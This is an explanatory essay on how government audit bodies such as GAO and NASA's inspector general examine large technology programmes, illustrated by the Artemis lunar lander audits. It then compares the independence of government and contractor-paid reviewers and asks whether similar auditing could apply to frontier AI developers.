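# Independent government audits of advanced technology programmes, and whether they can reach frontier AI

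## Government audit bodies and the kinds of audit they make

A government audit is an independent examination of how a public body spends money, follows the law or runs a programme. Nearly every country has a supreme audit institution, its highest public audit body, which stands outside the government it audits and publishes most of its reports. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO and its counterparts abroad have long audited large technology programmes such as fighter aircraft, spacecraft and government computer systems. These programmes often run late and over budget, and few people outside them can judge the engineering. Legislators and researchers now propose similar scrutiny for the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

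Auditors use the word "audit" more narrowly than most people do. *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common reference of the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), describes an audit as a comparison of evidence with a standard. The auditor collects facts and determines whether "information or actual conditions conform to established criteria". The standard may come from a law, a contract, a regulation or accepted good practice. Auditors should make it available to readers so that they can see how the auditors reached their judgement. An examiner who has no standard can still describe a programme or give an opinion of it, but that is not an audit in this sense.

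An audit also needs at least three parties: the auditor, a responsible party who runs or answers for what is being audited, and intended users, usually a legislature or the public, who rely on the result because they cannot check for themselves. The auditor has to be independent of the responsible party, which in practice means that the audited body does not control the auditor's appointment, pay or conclusions. A ministry may learn a good deal from an unpublished review of its own work, but the review does not inform the intended users.

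### The parts of a finding

A finding is a conclusion that an auditor draws by comparing evidence with a stated standard. American public auditors structure their findings according to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which they call the Yellow Book. Its rules on evidence and findings, in GAO's *Requirements*, divide a finding into four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect.

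In a hypothetical case, a transport ministry buys a new signalling system for eleven railway lines. The contract requires a twelve-week test at full traffic before any line opens (the standard, or criteria). Auditors find from the test logs that three lines opened after five weeks at half traffic (the condition). The programme office had cut the tests short to keep the opening date, and ministry rules let it do so without asking the safety engineers (the cause). Two of the three lines then broke down repeatedly, and the ministry paid train operators £4 million in compensation (the effect). The auditors recommend that the ministry forbid any office to shorten a test without the safety engineers' written agreement.

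A recommendation is an action that the auditor asks the audited body or the legislature to take. In most systems it is not binding. It usually addresses the cause, so a mistake about the cause produces bad advice. If the supplier had run out of test trains, the condition and the effect would be the same, but the new sign-off rule would achieve nothing. Cause is often the hardest element to establish, and GAO acknowledges that poor performance commonly has several causes. Effect can also be hard to establish, because the two lines might have broken down due to old track, regardless of how long the tests were.

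Not every finding needs all four elements. If a committee has asked only how far a programme has progressed, auditors can report the condition alone. Readers sometimes mistake such a status report for an unfinished audit, though it may be exactly what the legislature requested.

The evidence has to be sufficient, meaning there is enough to persuade a knowledgeable person, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant, valid and reliable. A large amount of evidence does not make up for weak evidence. Under the American rules, what auditors inspect or observe directly generally counts for more than what they learn indirectly, and evidence from an unbiased, knowledgeable outsider counts for more than evidence from the audited body's managers. When auditors use information from those managers, they should find out what the managers or other auditors did to check it. This matters a great deal in technology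 programmes, because the people who run them usually hold most of the data.

### Financial, compliance and performance audits

INTOSAI sorts public audits into three main types. A financial audit checks whether a body's accounts follow the reporting rules and are free from material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud serious enough to mislead a reader. A compliance audit checks whether an activity followed the rules that govern it, such as laws, budget resolutions, agreed terms or codes of conduct. A performance audit assesses whether a programme meets its aims at reasonable cost, which auditors describe as economy, efficiency and effectiveness.

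On the invented railway, financial auditors would check that the ministry's accounts show the right cost for the signalling. Compliance auditors would check that the ministry bought it lawfully and kept to the contract. Performance auditors would ask whether more trains now run, as the minister promised, and at what cost. The finding about shortened tests could come from a compliance or performance audit, and auditors often combine the two.

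The types also differ in who makes the first measurement. In a financial audit, the audited body draws up its own accounts and the auditor tests them, which auditors call an attestation engagement. Most performance audits use direct reporting, in which the auditor chooses the subject and criteria, does the measuring and reports the result. Direct reporting gives the auditor much more room to find things nobody had thought to declare, but it also leads to more disputes because the audited body never agreed to the criteria.

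American auditors classify their work a little differently. GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards) treats compliance as a possible objective of other work, not as a separate category. It divides attestation into three kinds. An examination gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. A review gives limited assurance, and its conclusion amounts to a statement that the auditor noticed nothing badly wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out steps settled with the parties in advance and reports the results without an opinion or conclusion. All three can produce a document with an auditor's name on it, so a reader who does not know the difference can easily mistake a report on agreed-upon procedures for an examination.

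### The audit bodies and whom they serve

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term. Orice Williams Brown is the acting Comptroller General. In early December 2026 a Senate committee voted 8–7 along party lines to advance Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, for the permanent post, according to the news site FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The full Senate has not yet decided.

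Work that Congress requests or mandates takes up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources, Orice Williams Brown told senators in April (*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). Mandates, which are instructions in statutes, resolutions or committee reports, make up about half of GAO's ongoing work. The provision after *Availability of information and inspection of records* in the U.S. Code requires the Comptroller General to evaluate a government programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. The Comptroller General may also start an evaluation without a request, but GAO reserves only limited resources for this.

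GAO's 2017 protocols for dealing with Congress give first priority to mandates, then to requests from congressional leaders and committee leaders, and then to requests from individual members. A committee's chair and its most senior member from the opposing party have equal priority, so the minority has a way to start an audit that the majority would not have chosen. GAO can decline a request. Before accepting one, it considers, among other things, its backlog, whether another body is already investigating, and whether the activity receives federal money or operates under federal law. Agencies, companies and private citizens are not in this ranking, but they can try to persuade a member of Congress to request an audit.

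This arrangement ties GAO's work to questions that lawmakers care about and gives its reports a ready audience, but a subject that interests no committee may wait a long time. Coverage also depends on staffing. GAO's budget for the 2026 financial year supports 3,353 full-time posts, and its request for 2027 would cut that to 3,210.

An inspector general is an auditor and investigator within a US agency who reports both to the agency's head and to Congress. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, counts more than 70 whose offices are established by law, 36 of whom the President appoints with the Senate's confirmation. The agencies listed in the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter include all fifteen cabinet departments. These offices carry out audits, investigations, inspections and evaluations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory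 Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They choose much of their own work, although Congress requires some audits by law, and agency heads, legislators and whistleblowers can all suggest subjects. An inspector general sees one agency closely and continuously, while GAO can follow a problem across several.

Elsewhere the legislature still receives the reports, but the auditor usually has more say over what to examine.

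| Body | Reports to | Who can ask for work |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | House of Commons, whose Public Accounts Committee questions officials on the reports | Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, decides, after taking account of the committee's proposals |
| Office of the Auditor General of Canada | House of Commons | The Auditor General decides; the cabinet may request an inquiry, and the Auditor General may decline if it would interfere with the office's main duties |
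| Australian National Audit Office | Parliament | The Auditor-General decides, with regard to the priorities of a joint parliamentary committee |
| European Court of Auditors | European Parliament and the Council, in which member governments sit | The Court decides; other EU institutions may ask for its opinion |
| France's Cour des comptes | Parliament, the government and the public | The Cour decides much of its programme; parliamentary committees and the prime minister may request inquiries |

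British law allows the Comptroller and Auditor General to examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department pursues a policy, but not to question the merits of the policy's objectives. An audit of a new warship can therefore conclude that the navy paid too much for it, but not that Britain needs no warships. GAO has more latitude because its work for Congress includes analysing policy options, but its performance audits also generally start from the aims Congress has set.

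France's Cour des comptes and Italy's Corte dei conti are courts, but the European Court of Auditors has no judicial power, despite its name. INTOSAI recognises audit courts as a distinct model, in which judges have authority over state accountants and other officials who must account to them. Some of these courts can impose personal penalties.

### What audit is not

People often use "audit" for several activities that sit close to it, and the confusion is at its worst in discussions of AI.

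A technical test measures what a system does under set conditions. Engineers who fire missiles at target drones, for example, learn how often the missiles hit. An auditor of the same missile programme would ask whether the tests followed the approved plan and whether the results justified the decision to buy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office, carries out technical tests of AI models by agreement with their developers. Many exercises that the AI industry calls audits are also technical tests, because they measure a model's behaviour without examining the company's conduct.

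Safety advisory panels offer expert judgement. Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, and its members advise both the agency and Congress on hazards. They can raise concerns based on experience before a relevant standard exists, but advice is easier to dismiss when no standard supports it.

Regulatory inspection is most like a compliance audit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors at nuclear power plants to check that the plants comply with their licences. But the commission also issues those licences and can order a plant to make changes or shut down, whereas an auditor normally reports to a third party and relies on others to act.

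Cost forecasters, such as the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office, estimate what a programme will cost. Their work overlaps with auditing, because auditors may test whether such an estimate followed good practice, and the Yellow Book allows performance audits that analyse the future. GAO also produces technology assessments, which describe a technology and give lawmakers policy options, not formal recommendations to a particular body. The list that Brown gave senators includes three on generative AI. They explain the technology and its effects, but they are not audits of the companies that make it.

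Criminal investigators ask whether a particular person broke the law, and they collect evidence that a prosecutor can use. Inspectors general both audit and investigate, usually in separate offices. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General Spotlights Mission Oversight and Fraud Detection in Semiannual Report* says that in the six months to March 2026 the audit staff issued four reports with 24 recommendations for improving how NASA runs its programmes, on subjects that included the contracts for its lunar landers. Over the same period, the investigators exposed a university professor who had concealed ties to the Chinese government while working on a NASA-funded project.

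### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago may no longer qualify.

A small number of private companies build frontier AI models. They also run most of the tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, decide what the results mean and choose how much to publish. Governments, customers and the public rely on the companies' statements and have little means of checking them. In auditing terms, the companies are the responsible party and the people who rely on their statements are the intended users, but these users largely lack an independent auditor. Advocates of AI audits want one who can see the internal evidence, compare it with a standard and report to people outside the company.

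Finding a standard to audit against may prove harder than finding an auditor. A railway contract specifies how long the tests must last, but for much of frontier AI no law or settled practice fixes how safe a model must be before its developer uses or releases it. An auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own published commitments, which the company can in most cases rewrite.

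## How auditors review a large technology programme

Auditors can measure a major NASA project against a definite cost and date, because NASA commits to both before it starts building. The crewed lunar lander is a useful case because NASA has made that commitment for a machine that depends on technology nobody has yet made work. The lander is part of Artemis, NASA's campaign to put astronauts on the Moon for the first time since 1972. It will carry a crew from lunar orbit to the surface and back to Orion, the capsule that will wait in orbit to bring them home. NASA is paying SpaceX to adapt its Starship vehicle as a lander and Blue Origin to develop a smaller one, Blue Moon.

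NASA's inspector general published an audit of the lander contracts on 10 March 2026, and GAO covered the landers that July in its yearly review of NASA's major projects.

### From request to published report

GAO reports on the status of NASA's large projects in response to a request in a House statement accompanying the 2009 appropriations act. *NASA* (2026) is the eighteenth report in the series, and the work took thirteen months, from June 2025 to July 2026.

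Auditors first decide what to cover and which questions to ask. GAO counts a NASA project as major if its expected lifetime cost is more than $250 million, and 36 projects qualified this year. GAO asked how the projects in development were doing on cost and schedule, what might go wrong next, and how staff cuts since March 2025 had affected NASA's management. According to the trade site New Space Economy, the inspector general asked whether the two lander companies were meeting their goals, whether NASA was supervising them well, and whether it was finding and reducing dangers to the crew. Both audits were of NASA, and neither set out to test an engine or decide whether Starship is the best way to reach the Moon.

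Auditors then design the review by deciding what evidence would answer each question and what standard to judge it against. For cost and schedule, GAO used the commitments NASA had made for each project. For crew safety, the inspector general could use NASA's requirements for spacecraft that carry people. GAO had no such standard for staffing, because no rule sets how many engineers a project needs, so it mostly described the effects that project offices reported.

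GAO gathered much of its evidence by questionnaire. The staff of NASA's chief financial officer filled in one on cost and schedule, and the project offices filled in others on technology, contractors and staffing. The auditors interviewed project staff or took written answers from them, and visited two sites, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. They checked what people had told them against status reports, schedules, risk assessments and design review documents. They also checked that the figures added up and asked NASA about unexplained changes. Three projects reported in January that they expected to cost less than planned, but GAO left those savings out of its analysis because NASA had not yet finalised them.

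The audited body sees a draft of the report before publication. GAO gave each project office the draft pages on its own project and gave NASA the whole draft. Officials could correct technical errors, add general comments and send a formal reply, which GAO printed with the report. The lander officials had no technical corrections, but noted that the draft did not reflect all the changes NASA was making to Artemis. This step gives officials a chance to press for gentler wording, but it also catches mistakes, and the auditors decide what to change.

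GAO sent the final report to the committees that oversee NASA and released it to the public the same day, 23 July. Auditors sometimes report before they finish an audit. In June, NASA's inspector general issued *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), an interim memorandum on cancelled Artemis hardware.

A programme can also change after an audit is finished. On 27 February, when the inspector general's lander review was complete, NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced a new plan for Artemis. The third mission, which was meant to make the first landing, will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with one or both landers. Two landing attempts should follow in 2028. The auditors acknowledged the change in an addendum, but wrote that they could not assess its effect on cost, schedule or engineering.

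### Measuring technology that does not yet work

Auditors can examine the promises NASA made about a lunar lander, the maturity of its parts, the dangers that worry the programme's own managers and the tests so far, but they can't check whether it lands until it has been built.

A baseline is the cost and completion date that an agency commits to and is judged against. NASA sets a project's baseline after the preliminary design, at a meeting it calls key decision point C. The project manager works to a tighter budget and schedule than the baseline, with some reserves of time and money, and headquarters can hold more. A project can therefore use up all of its manager's time and money and still be within its baseline. If development costs are likely to grow by 15 per cent, or a major milestone to slip by six months, NASA must report to Congress. If cost growth exceeds 30 per cent, Congress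 must reauthorise the programme for NASA to keep spending on it beyond a set period, and NASA sets a new baseline.

When a programme gets a new baseline, its earlier overrun no longer shows unless somebody keeps the original figures. GAO keeps them and uses them to calculate total overruns. The table, which uses GAO's data, shows how much an overrun depends on the baseline used. The launch tower in the table is Mobile Launcher 2, which NASA commissioned for a larger version of its Moon rocket and paused in February.

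| Project and yardstick | Starting figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, original baseline | $11.3 billion, April 2023 | $14.8 billion, April 2026 | 31 per cent more, three years late |
| Orion, baseline of August 2021 | $13.8 billion, May 2024 | $14.8 billion, April 2026 | 7 per cent more, almost two years late |
| Launch tower, builder's contract | $383 million in 2019 | Over $1.1 billion in 2026 | Nearly three times as much |
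| Launch tower, NASA's baseline | $1.87 billion | $1.87 billion | None reported |

Both Orion rows are correct. NASA set the later baseline partly because it had added a docking system to the capsule, and the pandemic had closed facilities, so some of the growth was not simply the result of bad management. But a reader who saw only the later row would miss most of that growth.

The tower shows why auditors also do their own calculations. NASA had reported no overrun on it. GAO compared the builder's forecast of the final bill with the allowance for risk in NASA's baseline. The forecast exceeded that allowance by more than $100 million, so the tower would probably have gone over its baseline if work had continued.

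A life-cycle cost estimate covers a project from first concept to the end of operations, so it includes costs that a contract price leaves out. SpaceX's lander contract could be worth about $4.3 billion and Blue Origin's about $3.1 billion, but the inspector general expects NASA to spend more than $18 billion on the lander programme by the end of the 2030 financial year. Even complete estimates for every project would not give the price of a Moon landing, which needs a rocket, a capsule, spacesuits and launch facilities as well as a lander. In 2019 GAO asked NASA for a cost estimate of the whole first landing mission, but NASA had not produced one by May 2026.

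An estimate is a single number, so auditors of unproven technology also want to know how likely it is to hold. NASA measures this with a joint cost and schedule confidence level. Analysts typically model the project's schedule, give each piece of work a range of possible costs and durations, and run the model thousands of times. If 7,000 runs out of 10,000 finish within both the budget and the deadline, the plan has a confidence level of 70 per cent. The result depends on how accurate the ranges are, and it becomes outdated. After the James Webb Space Telescope had technical problems in 2018, GAO recommended that NASA run the analysis again.

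A simpler version, the schedule risk analysis, covers only dates. GAO found in 2022 that NASA had not done one for Artemis II, the mission that flew astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NASA did one the following year, and officials told GAO that it had given them more realistic launch dates.

Engineers rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the system has worked in real use. Level 6 requires a representative prototype to work in conditions like those it will meet, such as the harsh conditions of space for a spacecraft. GAO advises projects to bring their critical technologies to level 6 by the preliminary design review, because changes cost more after that. It also checks what share of the engineering drawings a project has released by the critical design review, a later meeting where engineers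 judge whether the design is stable enough to build.

Auditors also read the risk register, the programme's own list of what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what is being done about it. Managers keep it for their own use, so they can be franker in it than in the public schedule. But it includes only the risks that someone has thought of and chosen to enter.

Test results are the most direct evidence, but they need interpretation. SpaceX launched Starship eleven times between April 2023 and the end of the inspector general's review. Several flights succeeded, but SpaceX lost the vehicle on the seventh, eighth and ninth. The auditors noted that each such loss can add one to three months to the schedule. When a test succeeds, they ask how closely it resembled the real mission. The inspector general used the NASA engineers' rule "Test Like You Fly" as the standard for this.

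### The inspector general's audit of the lander

The auditors praised how NASA contracted for the landers. Under a fixed-price contract, NASA pays an agreed sum when a company reaches a milestone, and the company bears any extra cost. NASA will buy a landing service and will not own the vehicles. NASA OIG's summary of the audit, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, reports that SpaceX's contract has grown by 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent. The increases are $253 million since SpaceX's award in 2021 and $13 million since Blue Origin's in 2023, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development* (2026). When SpaceX asked for more time, NASA obtained in return a test in which the uncrewed lander will lift off from the Moon.

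The praise covers the contract price, which is only part of what NASA spends. NASA had also spent more than half a billion dollars on what it calls insight, which means monitoring the companies' work and running its own analyses. By mid-2025 this took up 59 per cent of the lander programme's civil servants. A fixed price also hides problems from auditors, because a company covers the cost of its own problems and the government sees them mainly as delays. The price can still rise if NASA changes its requirements. A change to how the lander fits the spacesuits added $26.2 million to SpaceX's contract in 2023, and GAO has warned that the new Artemis plan could cause further increases.

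The auditors found much bigger problems with the schedule than with the cost. SpaceX's lander was at least two years late. The contract had called for delivery in June 2025, SpaceX asked for 15 more months, and NASA later moved the landing to June 2027. The auditors concluded that the lander would not be ready then either. Blue Origin was at least eight months behind, and nearly half of the formal requests for action from a 2024 design review were still open more than a year later.

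Refuelling in space is the main technical reason for SpaceX's delay. Starship cannot carry enough propellant from the ground to reach the Moon and land, so SpaceX plans to put a depot in Earth orbit, fill it with tanker flights, and fuel the lander from it. The propellants, liquid oxygen and methane, must stay extremely cold, and they gradually boil away. SpaceX has moved propellant between tanks inside one vehicle. A transfer between two vehicles was due in March 2025 but had slipped by a year when the auditors wrote. GAO recorded that SpaceX still had not done the transfer by May 2026.

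The number of tanker flights remains in dispute. The inspector general puts it at "more than 10", with no upper limit, while Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives 10 to 20.

Each company must land an uncrewed vehicle on the Moon before astronauts use its lander. The auditors objected that these test landers need not carry life-support equipment or airlocks, and that SpaceX's need not carry its elevator. Starship's cabin is about 35 metres above the ground, and astronauts have no other way back in if the elevator jams. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is 8 degrees. A lighter test vehicle also needs less propellant and fewer tanker flights, so the full refuelling sequence would not be tested until a crew depended on it. NASA officials told the auditors that they had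 left out life support after carefully weighing risk, cost and schedule.

NASA and SpaceX disagree most sharply about whether SpaceX's design meets NASA's requirement that a crew be able to steer by hand in every phase of flight, as Apollo astronauts did on each landing. NASA's own tracking shows the risk getting worse. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) quotes the auditors' reasoning at length. If the two sides do not agree before the critical design review, automation could become the only way to land, or SpaceX would have to make late and slow changes. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, which is permission to depart from the requirement.

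NASA has granted such a waiver before, to SpaceX for Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. But SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years by then, and it will have no comparable record with the lander. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control. The auditors asked NASA to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed. The auditors did not recommend either requiring manual control or waiving it.

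They also found that NASA could not rescue a crew whose lander failed on the surface or could not get back to Orion. NASA has ruled out a rescue capability for the early missions because it would be very expensive, requiring extra supplies, a rapid launch and somewhere safe for the crew to wait. The auditors criticised the studies NASA uses to judge whether a crew could survive a fire or a major breakdown. These studies come too late to change the design cheaply, consider only one disaster at a time, and do not properly cover how the crew would survive the days afterwards. The auditors recommended that NASA extend the studies, and NASA agreed to this too. They made five recommendations in total but did not recommend a rescue vehicle.

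The other three recommendations dealt with contract management, which is ordinary audit work. NASA lets the companies use its facilities and services under agreements attached to the contracts, and it had no clear procedure for agreements that a company later cancelled or changed. After fixing this, NASA cut $1.5 million from SpaceX's contract. The one recommendation NASA resisted was to update the contract clause on government resources, which it agreed only to review.

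### What a yearly series adds

In July GAO listed SpaceX's lander as having no delay against its baseline, four months after the inspector general had found a delay of at least two years. Both were right because they used different schedules. The inspector general measured from the contract SpaceX won in 2021, while GAO used the baseline NASA set in December 2023, which ends with a readiness review in February 2028. GAO reported that important tests were more than a year behind, but that the delays had not yet pushed the project past that date, which NASA was reviewing.

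GAO's report covers NASA's 36 major projects, not just the lander. Together they will cost at least $70 billion over their lives. Eighteen are in development, and most of those reported no new delay or overrun in the past year. The new overruns came to about $501 million, nearly all of it on Orion and the larger Moon rocket that NASA has since dropped. Total overruns since the original baselines reached $4.7 billion, and Orion accounts for 73 per cent of that.

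The totals from a single audit can mislead because the list of projects changes from year to year. Total delay rose by eleven months in the past year, although the remaining projects made up a month overall. The total rose because two projects that were ahead of schedule left the list and no longer offset the others' delays. Next year, changes to the list will make the totals look better. Orion has flown and will leave, along with other finished projects, and GAO will stop counting the larger rocket. On GAO's figures, those departures would cut the total overrun from $4.7 billion to about $0.4 billion even if no remaining project improved. GAO warns readers about this, and it can separate real improvement from turnover because it has asked NASA similar questions each year.

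The series also shows how one project's schedule slipped. GAO found in 2021 and 2023 that NASA planned to develop SpaceX's lander much faster than its other spaceflight programmes, although the lander was more complex. By November 2023 GAO judged a landing in 2025 unlikely. According to Payload's *US moon landers face risks from fire, mass and prop transfer*, GAO's 2025 report still listed the lander's preliminary and critical design reviews as due that year. When the inspector general reported in March 2026, SpaceX planned the critical design review for August. Refuelling in orbit was among the lander's top risks in both 2025 and 2026. Repeated audits can show that the work needed to remove such a risk keeps being delayed, which a single audit cannot.

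Auditors who question every project at once can also find problems before they affect the accounts. NASA lost more than 4,000 civil servants in 2025, about 22 per cent of the total, and 25 of the 36 projects reported effects. Most coped by giving the work to the remaining staff, but some fared worse. DAVINCI, a planned Venus probe, lost people in leading engineering and management posts and had to scale back work meant to reduce its risks. None of this has yet shown up as a large overrun, but NASA's personnel officials said the full impact had still to appear. GAO pointed to the earlier case of Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, which launched a year late, partly because it lacked staff in critical positions. The problem added about $132 million to its development costs.

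### Programme data and forecasts

Auditors of a programme like this depend on the programme for most of their facts. NASA fills in the questionnaires, writes the status reports and decides when to change an estimate, and much of its information about the landers comes from SpaceX and Blue Origin. GAO's 2026 table lists ten projects in development with no change from the previous year, but NASA was reviewing the cost or schedule of four of them and had cancelled a fifth. For those five, "no change" means that NASA had not supplied a new figure. GAO explains this in the notes, but people will repeat its statement that most projects reported no delay.

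Interviews, cross-checks and independent calculations reduce the dependence but do not end it. Auditors can catch a forecast that does not fit a baseline, as with the launch tower, but a problem that no engineer has written down is much harder to catch.

Auditors can get round the difficulty by setting aside the programme's own account and looking at how similar programmes turned out. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) reviewed a plan to land on the Moon by late 2024, which NASA had brought forward from 2028. SpaceNews reported that the auditors used the average delay in recent major spaceflight programmes to estimate that the lander could be up to 3.4 years late, which would push the landing to as late as 2028. NASA is now aiming for 2028. The auditors didn't need to understand the lander's engines to make this estimate, and so far it has held up far better than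 NASA's schedule.

Most audit findings about the future are judgements about risk, which are hard to prove or disprove from later events. The auditors wrote that SpaceX could ask for a waiver of the manual control requirement. They would not be wrong if SpaceX never asked, because they were describing a narrowing choice, not predicting what the company would do.

NASA's limit on the risk of losing the crew is 1 in 30 for an early Artemis landing mission as a whole, and the agency estimates that Starship is within its limits. The inspector general pointed out that early Apollo and Space Shuttle flights were riskier than NASA believed at the time. One safe landing would do little to show whether NASA's estimates are right. If the true risk were 1 in 30, the crew would come home about 97 times in 100. If it were 1 in 10, three times the limit, they would still come home 90 times in 100.

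## Independence, and how government auditors differ from reviewers paid by the contractor

NASA's engineers, SpaceX's engineers and the inspector general's auditors have all studied the dangers a crew will face on the Moon. The engineers knew more about Starship, but only the auditors could publish their doubts without permission from NASA or SpaceX. Rules also prevented the agency and the company from choosing which questions the auditors asked.

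The Yellow Book distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if outside pressure does not affect their judgement. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would have no reason to suspect that it does. Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, so outsiders have to judge independence by looking at who holds power over the auditor.

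### Five tests

Five questions cover most of that power.

1. Who appoints the auditor, and who can remove them? An auditor whom the audited party can dismiss has a reason not to offend it.
2. Who pays? A fee or a budget can shrink after an unwelcome report without anybody giving an order.
3. Who chooses the question? An honest answer to a harmless question tells the public very little.
4. Who holds the right of access? Some auditors have a legal power to see records, people, sites or systems. Others see what the audited party agrees to show them.
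5. Who decides on publication? If the audited party does, critical reports may never leave the building.

One weakness in a review's independence can undo its other strengths. Suppose the supplier of the invented railway's signals hires outside engineers on a contract it cannot cancel, pays them in advance, opens every test log and lets them examine whatever they like, but decides which of their reports to release. Passengers would then see only the reports that the supplier was happy with.

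An auditor can also be independent of one party to a contract but not the other. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks whether military suppliers' prices and bills are justified, is independent of the suppliers but belongs to the Pentagon, which signs the contracts. It is therefore an outsider when judging whether a company overcharged, but closer to an internal reviewer when judging whether the Pentagon managed the contract badly.

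### Seven reviewers compared

The table applies the tests to seven reviewers. An independent verification firm is an engineering company that repeats or checks a contractor's analysis, often of software. The company under review chooses, pays or employs the reviewers in the bottom three rows, so they are contractor-side reviewers even if they are honest.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who chooses the question | What access rests on | Who decides on publication |
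|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | President appoints the head with the Senate's consent; only Congress can remove | Congress | Mostly Congress | Law | GAO |
| Inspector general of a large agency | President appoints with the Senate's consent and can remove after notifying Congress | Congress, in most cases | Mostly the inspector general | Law | The inspector general |
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | Pentagon | Congress, through the Pentagon | Pentagon contracting officials and the agency's managers | Law and contract | Pentagon; few reports become public |
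| NASA's safety panel | NASA's Administrator | NASA | The panel, NASA and Congress | NASA's cooperation | The panel |
| Contractor's internal audit staff | The company | The company | The company's managers and board | The company's own rules | The company |
| Verification firm hired by the contractor | The contractor | The contractor | The contractor, in the contract | The contract | Usually the contractor |
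| Evaluator hired by an AI company | The AI company | The AI company | Both sides, by negotiation | The contract | Both sides, by negotiation |

GAO is the most independent, though it is badly placed to audit Congress, which funds it and requests most of its audits. Its main advantage is that it can publish findings over the objection of the agency it audited, and the committee that requested the work will want to read them. An inspector general can do the same from inside a single agency and has criminal investigators on staff.

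The Defense Contract Audit Agency can inspect a company's plant and books while the work is still going on. Under *10 U.S.C. § 3841*, its director can subpoena records that the Pentagon has a right to audit, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. (The same law gives GAO its own access rights.) But the Pentagon's right to audit mainly covers contracts in which the price depends on the company's costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the government can usually audit only any cost data that the company had to certify when it negotiated the deal.

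Contractor-side reviewers can do things that none of these bodies can. A company's internal auditors can sit in on a design meeting, read unfinished work and get a manager to fix a problem the same week. A verification firm can build its own model of a guidance system and compare its results with those of the contractor's model, a kind of engineering that government auditors seldom do. An evaluator working for an AI company can test a model before its public release, when the company can still change it.

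Companies open their files to reviewers they pay partly because they keep control over the review. They can settle confidentiality terms, see drafts and choose someone else next time. That control also makes outsiders doubt the result, and most proposals for AI auditing are meant to weaken it while keeping the access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of frontier models use only public information and public products, and that developers who share more do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even the best current practice reaches only the lowest of the paper's four proposed assurance levels, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Several of the paper's authors work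 for METR and Apollo Research, which assess models in cooperation with developers. They know these arrangements from experience, but their organisations would also gain from a larger market for audits.

An evaluator who takes no fee from a developer still depends on its invitation to see the next model. Being part of government does not remove this dependence. CAISI is not paid by the developers, but it still needs their agreement to get access to their models.

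### Evidence that payment biases a review

An auditor who wants a client's business next year has a financial reason to please the client this year, and the client can look for a more obliging auditor. The auditor may be able to do this without lying, by running one test fewer or accepting a doubtful explanation. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, threatening to punish dishonest auditors would do little, because biased auditors believe they are being fair.

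Credit ratings offer some evidence. Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, but a few agencies charge investors instead. In 2011, Strobl and Xia compared how one agency of each type rated the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In the same year, Griffin and Tang found that, inside one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. Both results fit the argument, but neither comes from an experiment, and two agencies or two teams can differ in many ways besides who pays them.

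The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and each hires and pays its own auditor. The audit team is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors and plant managers said in interviews that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Taking the readings properly cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of them. The regulator thought the reports worthless and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, and lost.

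Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 plants that had to use private audit firms in two polluted regions and put half of them, at random, into a reformed system. The other half carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

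- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom a random draw had assigned to it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat, but the visits themselves were unannounced.
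- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings.

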